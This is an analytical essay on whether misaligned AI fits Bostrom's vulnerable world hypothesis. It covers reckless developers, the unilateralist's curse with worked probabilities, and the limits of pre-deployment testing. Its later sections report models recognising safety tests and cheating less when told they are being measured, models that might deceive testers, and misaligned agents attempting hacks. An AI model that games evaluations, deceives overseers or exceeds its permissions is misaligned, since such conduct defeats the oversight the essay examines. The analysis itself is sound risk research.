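# Misaligned AI and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis: Which Type of Vulnerability It Is, and Whether Surveillance and Global Governance Follow

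## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless policing and global governance have by then become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Much of the controversy since then has been about the remedies he considers, which include constant surveillance of whole populations and an authority able to overrule any state. Writers often propose advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as an example of a technology that could cause such devastation, though it fits the hypothesis less neatly than a new weapon would.

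### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as a hand reaching into a giant urn. Each ball in the urn is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to particularly wise technology policy. He adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

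No invention has yet ruined the civilization that produced it, but some have ended other civilizations. The ships and weapons that Europeans used to extend their power overseas were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies, as well as machines.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by altering the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom then imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because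 he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, and physicists elsewhere would have discovered the method themselves. No government could confiscate all the glass and batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy one city after another. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, some kind of order survives, but people live without electricity or glass, under police raids and networks of informers.

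Bostrom concedes that the urn is an obviously flawed picture of research, because nobody could steer research if the colour of every ball were a complete surprise. He suggests giving the balls textures that loosely hint at their colours, tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. This version fits AI better than the simple urn does, because several companies are trying to build the same technology after years of public warnings that it might be dangerous.

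### The exact claim

Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if people keep developing technology, they will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that makes civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The opening "if" matters because a civilization that stopped inventing might never reach the dangerous level. Bostrom names no technology and no date, which makes the claim hard to test. A catastrophe could confirm it, but a long run of safe inventions would show only that the black ball had not been drawn yet. He also writes of "a set of capabilities", so the danger could come from a combination of inventions that are each harmless enough alone.

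"Extremely likely" is a high threshold, although Bostrom attaches no number to it. A technology with a one-in-ten chance of killing a billion people would not make the hypothesis true, because the default outcome would be survival in nine cases out of ten. Building it would still be appalling, and a government might reasonably go to great lengths to prevent it. A person can therefore believe that AI is dangerous enough to justify drastic measures without believing that it meets Bostrom's definition.

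The "unless" makes the hypothesis's prediction of catastrophe conditional. A civilization can stabilize itself against a vulnerability, which means changing the semi-anarchic default condition enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. How much has to change depends on the danger. A vulnerability can also disappear, as the easy bomb would if somebody invented an affordable defence against it or people lost the means of making it. If neither happened, the world would stay vulnerable permanently.

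### The semi-anarchic default condition

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes as having three features. First, preventive policing is limited. No state can monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a gravely illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely across a very large number of actors. Many people and states act to a substantial degree from perceived self-interest, for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

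Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above the state. Bostrom's term, the "semi-anarchic default condition", also covers a lack of control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to stop every murder. Societies can live with that failure because one murderer can do only limited harm, and the worry is what happens once individuals can do much more. Bostrom adds "semi" because anarchy is a matter of degree, so a civilization can leave the condition partially, or in one respect but not another.

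### How bad is devastation?

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold also far exceeds the Great Depression, when world output probably shrank by no more than 15 per cent and had largely bounced back a few years later.

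Bostrom also describes a stricter variant, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects. He prefers a lower threshold because he wants to know whether the default outcome is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, and an outcome well short of extinction can be that bad. He supposes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

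The choice of threshold matters for AI because much of the debate concerns the existential version of the hypothesis. Evidence that an AI system could cause a disaster on the scale of a billion deaths would support the ordinary version but leave the existential one open. Conversely, AI systems might permanently take power from humanity while killing few people and while the economy grew. This would meet neither the death threshold nor the economic one, so it would count under the ordinary version only if we judged the loss of human self-government to be "at least as bad as" a disaster that did.

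### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. His types are Type-0, Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b, and Type-1 is the simplest.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to make devastation extremely likely while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. The example is "easy nukes", in which a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the case might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the case would qualify, because only one group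 would need to succeed.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and face incentives to do so. One example is "safe first strike," a hypothetical Cold War in which either superpower could wipe out the other's nuclear arsenal by attacking first, so that mutual fear alone could start the war. The harm may also be a matter of chance, since an actor can profit from a gamble whose possible losses fall on everyone else, without their agreement. This is called a risk externality. Bostrom mentions in a note that a race to build superintelligent machines could take this form.

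In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating. The example scenario is "worse global warming", in which no single emitter could cause devastation, but ordinary emissions together heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discovery leads by default to inadvertent devastation. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Bostrom uses "inadvertent" strictly. The people in charge must have honestly believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, so that they would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. If they saw the risk and took it only because a rival might get there first,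 the case belongs under Type-2a, although the accident might look the same.

The types differ in how common the dangerous motive has to be. Type-1 requires only a rare motive, because the ability to destroy is so widespread that someone who wants to use it is bound to have it. Both forms of Type-2 require a common one. If only one in a million leaders would ever order a first strike, a handful of leaders with the power to do so would not be very alarming. The situation is alarming when the incentives would lead a normal person in that position to strike. Type-0 requires no bad motive, and Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of Type-1, with the number of ill-intentioned people set to zero.

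### Four responses, and what Bostrom leaves open

There are in principle four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives so that they no longer span the wide human range, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom expects the first two to offer little general protection. Halting all invention would require nearly ending creative work everywhere, and he thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He does endorse what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive before the threats or soon after. He also points out that a Type-1 technology may need only one willing user in the world, so changing motives helps little unless it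 shrinks the apocalyptic residual to nothing.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Policing would address the danger from individuals. In Bostrom's notorious sketch of it, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Governance would address the danger from states and other strong organizations that have reason to break any agreement. Some vulnerabilities would require both, because a state might be able to police a dangerous activity but refuse to.

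Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he declines to judge whether either would be desirable all things considered, and he says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he considers them well known already.

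Bostrom's case for the drastic remedies also concerns general protection against black balls that nobody can yet describe. In particular fields where a black ball seems likely, he suggests starting with partial measures. For biotechnology, these include background checks for laboratory staff, better tracking of equipment, and protection for whistleblowers. People can already describe the danger from AI in some detail, so the argument for general protection does not automatically apply to it.

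### Misaligned AI and its deployment

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals, so a system can end up pursuing something its developers did not intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. It reports that frontier developers, the organizations that build the most capable AI of their time, have found no clear method for doing this reliably. Its authors work at Apollo Research, which studies alignment failures, but leaders of the frontier companies publicly admit much the same.

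Taken literally, though, misalignment is a very easy condition to meet. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the word to any system whose objectives don't reflect the constraints humans intended.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that, by that standard, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It would be neither surprising nor very worrying if developers built such systems. An argument that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity needs a much stronger sense of "misaligned", and evidence of minor misalignment does not show that AI will be misaligned in that sense. Here, "misaligned AI" means a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that could lead it to cause a catastrophe.

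"Deployment" also has broad and narrow senses. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, it means building AI into critical and widely connected infrastructure, such as military command, logistics and intelligence. In everyday use, it suggests a public launch. Neither sense covers what Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call internal deployment, in which a developer makes a system available only within its own organization. They examined more than 20 passed or proposed US and EU legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release. The broad sense is the useful one for judging risk. In that sense, deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether it is available to the public or only to the company's own staff.

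AI developers now use their own systems internally on a very large scale. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering at the developer Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. These figures come from voluntary disclosures, and each company uses its own measures, so they are of little use for comparing firms. But they show that a system can do a great deal of work before any customer sees it. The year's first real-world incidents of what Pistillo and colleagues call bounded loss of control, meaning serious but containable, all began in internal deployment. Misaligned agents have also tried to hack government websites and outside companies, though none of these incidents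 comes near the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

Some researchers nevertheless expect the default to get much worse as systems improve. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. Only a small minority of the pathways it maps from that state stay safe for as long as the system is in service. It argues that economic and strategic pressure makes it implausible that society will avoid the state altogether. The mapping is conceptual and doesn't measure probabilities, but like Bostrom's argument, it treats disaster as the default unless strong safeguards prevent it.

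No one intends the harm that misaligned AI would cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A terrorist who uses an AI system to make a pathogen falls under malicious use and fits Type-1 easily. Loss of control falls under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

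The best-known part of the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns people who want to cause destruction and the surveillance that might be needed to catch them in time. Misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted, because its developers were careless, overconfident, or afraid that a rival would get ahead. Deploying an AI system is not generally a crime, and most people who do it expect to do some good. It is therefore not obvious which of the hypothesis's four types of vulnerability such a catastrophe would belong to, if any, and the choice of remedy depends on the answer.

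## Can a catastrophe that nobody wants count as a vulnerability?

A catastrophe that nobody wants can count as a vulnerability under Bostrom's definitions, because Type-0, his limiting case of Type-1, needs no ill-intentioned actors. But Type-0 involves "normally responsible" people, who go ahead after giving a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. A developer who skips that scrutiny, or who sees the danger and deploys anyway, isn't normally responsible, but also doesn't want to destroy anything and so isn't part of the apocalyptic residual. Such a developer therefore falls somewhere between Type-0 and Type-1.

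### A small fraction of a very large number

"Easy nukes" are dangerous because even a tiny fraction of the world's population is a lot of people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and that no threat of punishment would stop them. One in a million of the world's roughly eight billion people is about 8,000. If the bomb is easy enough to make, nearly all of them could build one. No single bomber could ruin civilization, but a few hundred, acting separately, could destroy a few hundred cities.

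Bostrom estimates that even halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be. It might let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, and he treats each of the roughly four tenfold steps in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers offsets less than a third of one step, so it would save civilization only in the few cases where the original number was barely enough to destroy it.

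Some of the bombers in this scenario don't want destruction for its own sake. An extortionist, for example, would rather collect a ransom than set off the bomb. So even in the standard example of Type-1, part of the damage comes from people who accept a terrible risk to get something else.

### From malice to recklessness

We could define a "reckless residual", analogous to the apocalyptic residual, as the share of capable actors who don't want harm but would deploy dangerous AI anyway because they misjudge or accept the risk. Bostrom does not use this term, and his definition of Type-1 requires people who would act to destroy civilization. But in both cases, one willing actor among several capable ones may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

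Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a similar comparison in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, arguing that recklessness "can be equally dangerous" when many groups hold a powerful technology, since the least risk-averse group decides for everyone. In their example, a research team hoping to save lives publishes an AI model with biological skills, and somebody else might use it to make a weapon. That catastrophe still requires a malicious person, but recklessly deploying a misaligned AI could cause one by itself.

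The apocalyptic residual is a tiny share of billions of people, whereas the reckless residual is a share, perhaps a large one, of the few organizations able to build frontier AI. One person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, while one reckless developer among five, though a far higher rate, would be a single dangerous actor that a government could at least identify. The number of reckless developers would grow if dangerous AI became cheap to build.

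Deterrence should also work better on developers, who generally want to stay alive, keep their money and avoid prison. Threatening to punish a catastrophe would achieve little, because a developer who believes a system is safe expects no punishment, and after a real catastrophe there might be no court left to impose one. The penalty would have to be for deploying a system without adequate checks. Even that might not deter some developers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that under especially fierce competition, in a military conflict, or for a large enough prize, some actors may knowingly accept a non-trivial risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment.

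A reckless developer may be wrong about the facts, in which case evidence can change their mind. It can't do the same for a nihilist, who already agrees with everyone else about what the bomb does. But good evidence is difficult to get if the AI system deceives the people testing it, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns it might. Whether persuasion and incentives can make developers more careful in practice is a separate problem.

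The reckless also have far more resources than those who want a catastrophe. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Aum was well funded by terrorist standards, but frontier developers have billions of dollars and many of the world's best researchers, and they do not need to hide their work.

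Finally, AI developers are more likely to make the same mistake. Thousands of would-be bombers have unrelated grievances, so if one loses interest, the others carry on. AI developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff. A test that falsely reassures one company will probably falsely reassure its rivals too.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions do not solve the problem of the least cautious actor. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each take some action alone, and want to take it only if it would serve the common good. Nobody knows the action's true value, so if everyone relies on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides the outcome. That member's estimate tends to be too high, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.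 In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that the true value of deploying an AI system is −1, so that everyone would be better off without it. Each developer's estimate equals this true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer deploys if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. Each developer has about a 16 per cent chance of making an error that large.

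If each of *N* developers deploys with probability *p*, the probability that at least one deploys is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.16, five developers all hold back with probability 0.84^5, or 42 per cent, so the probability that at least one deploys is 58 per cent. With twenty developers, it is 97 per cent. None of the developers in the example is selfish, and their average estimate is accurate.

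The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI. If all developers made exactly the same error, adding more developers would make no difference. The table also gives an intermediate case, in which half the variance of each developer's error comes from a shared source.

| Chance that at least one deploys wrongly | One developer | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
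| Independent errors | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| Half of the variance shared | 16% | 41% | 65% |
| Identical errors | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but when they lead to a wrong deployment, several developers are likely to deploy together. A bias towards optimism would make wrong deployment more likely. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if estimates are typically too high, even one actor may be likely to go ahead wrongly. In the example above, if developers overestimated the value of deployment by half a standard deviation on average, the chance of a wrong deployment with independent errors would rise to 31 per cent for one developer and 84 per cent for five.

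If the five developers pooled their independent estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a wrong deployment would fall from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. A majority vote would reduce it to about 3 per cent. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, so in the intermediate case averaging would still leave a chance of about 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people often still disagree after sharing all their evidence, so they recommend a norm that people act on the group's decision even when they disagree with it.

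*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that perfectly rational developers could partly escape the curse without talking to each other. An actor's choice affects the outcome only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably judged the action harmful. A rational actor should take that into account and hesitate. But if everyone always hesitates, their restraint is no evidence of what they think, and each actor again has a reason to trust their own judgment. The solution is for actors with a favourable impression to go ahead only some of the time. In a group of 15 whose judgments are each right 75 per cent of the time, each such actor should go ahead with a probability of about 15 per cent. As such a group grows, the chance that somebody wrongly acts levels off at around 42 per cent instead of approaching certainty. That is still a bad record for people who all want the right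 outcome, and a majority vote does much better.

The example also depends on how large the errors are compared with the harm. If deployment were worth −3 and the errors stayed the same size, the chance that at least one of twenty developers would go ahead would be under 3 per cent. The curse is therefore most dangerous where evidence is poor and informed people reach very different conclusions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks existing institutions contain it in most of ordinary life. A chemist can safely put forward a doubtful drug candidate because later trials exist to catch the dangerous ones, and a city trying to alter the global climate would face a great deal of international opposition. He makes exceptions for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three descriptions.

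Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had first polled everyone with access to them. The reply is that lone successes may be more memorable than lone failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse was a useful counterweight. The historical objection seems to me good against a general rule of conformity but weak in the case of AI catastrophe, because a society can benefit from many failed experiments only if it survives them.

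So a group of well-meaning developers could make a disaster very likely. It is less clear whether they would make it "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires. Only a handful of organizations build frontier AI, and even if a single wrong deployment would devastate civilization, 58 per cent is well short of near certainty. The figure would be higher if developers faced the same choice many times.

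### Accident, misuse and structure

Much writing on AI risk divides it into accidents, in which systems behave in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use them maliciously. A reckless deployment fits neither category well. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions. A new technology might, for example, create trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance.

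In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that people should stop using these terms without heavy qualification. He argues that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects negligent deployment by people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of human extinction for a large personal benefit. He considers most of the extinction risk from AI structural, as with climate change.

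Several researchers replied that Krueger had misread the word "accident". John Wentworth associates it with industrial disasters in which an obvious risk went unaddressed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" does more to excuse developers because it suggests that no particular organization was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but he worried that if the structural description were dropped, people would conclude that developers need only be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution.

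Evan Murphy suggested "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would find no reckless feelings in themselves and conclude that the warning was for somebody else. He would rather people examined the AI system's properties than argued about its developers' psychology. I think he is right about how people would react, and his objection also applies to the phrase "reckless residual", because an organization can belong to the residual without anyone in it feeling reckless.

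This argument is partly about words, but it also involves a real distinction. Lawyers separate recklessness, where someone knows of a risk and takes it anyway, from negligence, where they should have known, and from pure accident, where nobody could have been expected to know. The reckless residual includes both reckless and negligent actors in this legal sense. Better evidence might stop a negligent developer, but a reckless one already knows the risk and needs a different incentive. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as saying that negligent but unintended catastrophes fall between accident and misuse, and may make up most of the danger.

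It is harder to say whether anyone intended the harm when the AI system has goals of its own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to the killing of almost everyone, according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. One of its categories is intent by the AI itself. A misaligned system that set out to kill people would count as intentional killing, even if everyone who built and deployed it meant well. Bostrom's types depend on the motives of the people involved, so for his purposes the same catastrophe would still be one that nobody wanted.

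Critch and Tsimerman also describe a catastrophe in which nobody intends to kill. Machines gradually take over the economy and politics, until farmland is worth more for solar panels than for crops and most people starve. It would be hard to point to one reckless deployment, so an unwanted catastrophe does not always require an unusually reckless actor.

### Are reckless developers too incompetent to matter?

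Building the most capable AI in the world is difficult, and the habits that make a company careless about safety might also make it bad at engineering. If so, almost no company in the reckless residual could build such a system, and the analogy with Type-1 would fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were and remain giants of their industries. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a July 2025 news report that Elon Musk's xAI had won a US Defense Department contract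 while its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

These examples show that a company can be both powerful and careless, but not that carelessness usually helps companies succeed, since they leave out the careless firms that failed. Volkswagen is also an awkward comparison, because its cheating was deliberate and had little to do with misjudging a risk. But the objection holds only if recklessness almost completely rules out competence, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute that. The objection is also doubtful for AI in particular, because making a system capable and making it pursue the intended goals are different problems, and a company could excel at the first while failing at the second. Customers would notice much sooner if a system could not write working software than if it was only pretending to share its developer's goals.

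Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call even the more cautious companies reckless. Their example is Anthropic. They say it has changed its voluntary safety commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them, and its chief executive has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. They do not believe any team using modern methods could build superintelligence without disaster. If they are right, incompetence offers no protection, but "residual" is the wrong word because every developer shares the failing. It would be dangerous even if there were only two developers, and the type of vulnerability would depend on whether developers would still deploy if they could all agree to wait.

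## Would careful, coordinated developers deploy misaligned AI by mistake?

Careful developers who had all agreed to wait until AI was safe could still deploy a misaligned system if misleading evidence convinced them it was safe. Any resulting catastrophe would be a Type-0 case, because it would come from a hidden risk and would have happened even without rivalry between developers. Whether misaligned AI fits this type depends on what "hidden" means and how much developers can learn by testing a system before deploying it.

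### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a nuclear explosion, which would be hotter than anything in Earth's history, might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed this. Even so, Bostrom quotes a 1946 report in which the physicists called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

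The designers of the hydrogen bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The bomb used lithium as fuel, and they had assumed that only one of lithium's two main isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this was a serious experiment in a hard science, and that the stakes were known to be high.

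Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the physicists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity. He imagines a world, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", where a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere for a reason as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, and life on Earth ends in 1945.

### The coordination test

Bostrom thinks "Castle Bravissimo" is ambiguous, although it looks like a perfect example of Type-0. Suppose the calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might not wait, so they might have tested the bomb to stop Germany from getting one first. A resulting disaster would fit Type-2a because rivalry would have caused it, even though nobody intended it.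 Type-0 covers only cases in which actors would have gone ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

Bostrom's clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter. Strange matter might be more stable than normal matter, and a particle accelerator might produce a strangelet, a small, negatively charged clump of it that would attract atomic nuclei and convert them. No laboratory needs to run such an experiment before an enemy does, so rivalry does little to excuse running it. Bostrom admits that rivalry may still play some part, because governments compete for scientific prestige. The officials who fund accelerators may also value curiosity more, and safety less, than taxpayers do.

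### Is the danger from AI hidden?

At first sight, misaligned AI is a poor candidate for Type-0, because people have argued about the danger in public for years. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) lists laws and codes that already cover loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. The developers acknowledge the problem too. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A company that believes this would presumably slow down if its rivals did. If it kept going and disaster followed, the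 case would fail the coordination test, and competitive pressure would better explain the disaster.

But a particular risk can be hidden even when everyone knows about the general danger. Before Trinity, Los Alamos knew about Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and in "Castle Bravissimo" the physicists check for ignition and get the answer wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that hydrogen bombs were dangerous but didn't foresee that lithium-7 would add to the yield. Similarly, developers can know that AI systems are sometimes misaligned without knowing whether a particular system is.

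The people in charge may also have heard a warning and not believed it. Bostrom's test depends on what they honestly expect, so a developer who read all the arguments that disaster would follow, checked them properly and rejected them could still make a Type-0 mistake. It would be harder to excuse a developer who rejected them because the alternative was expensive.

A more serious difficulty is that the Type-0 reading requires devastation to be the technology's default outcome. If one system in a hundred had a catastrophic defect that testing missed, the result would be a terrible accident, but most such systems would be harmless. The defect therefore has to be common as well as hard to detect. Current training methods might, for instance, regularly produce very capable systems that behave well until they have the means to do otherwise, but nobody has shown that they do. The reading is plausible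 only to the extent that such a defect would also get past careful developers' tests.

### Systems that recognise a test

A passed test is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have failed. Suppose one system in ten is dangerously misaligned, safe systems pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and dangerous ones pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Now suppose dangerous systems recognise the test half the time, and behave as well as safe ones when they do. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. If dangerous systems always recognise the test, the developers' estimate should stay at 10 per cent after a pass.

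These numbers are invented, but AI systems do recognise tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's testing of the model, reported significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test much more often than its predecessors had, according to its own card. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings.

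A model's ability to recognise a test would be harmless if it did not affect the model's behaviour. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined records of behavioural audits with tools that partly reveal a model's internal state. In 43 per cent of those records, signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It might have made the model more honest, less honest or just more cautious.

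A small outside experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, in an artificial setting that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the setting measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

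Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. The better behavior in real use is reassuring, but it is worrying that the models' results depend so much on what they take the test's purpose to be, because a misaligned system with a reason to pass would try to work out that purpose.

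### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a general way to think about this problem. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the figure they reach assumes that their own argument is sound. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The total probability is then:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

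Suppose a developer concludes that deploying a system carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument for this figure contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 20 per cent. The cases in which the argument is sound contribute 0.9 × 0.1 per cent, or 0.09 per cent, to the overall risk. The cases in which it is flawed contribute 0.1 × 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. The total is about 2.1 per cent, roughly twenty times the developer's figure.

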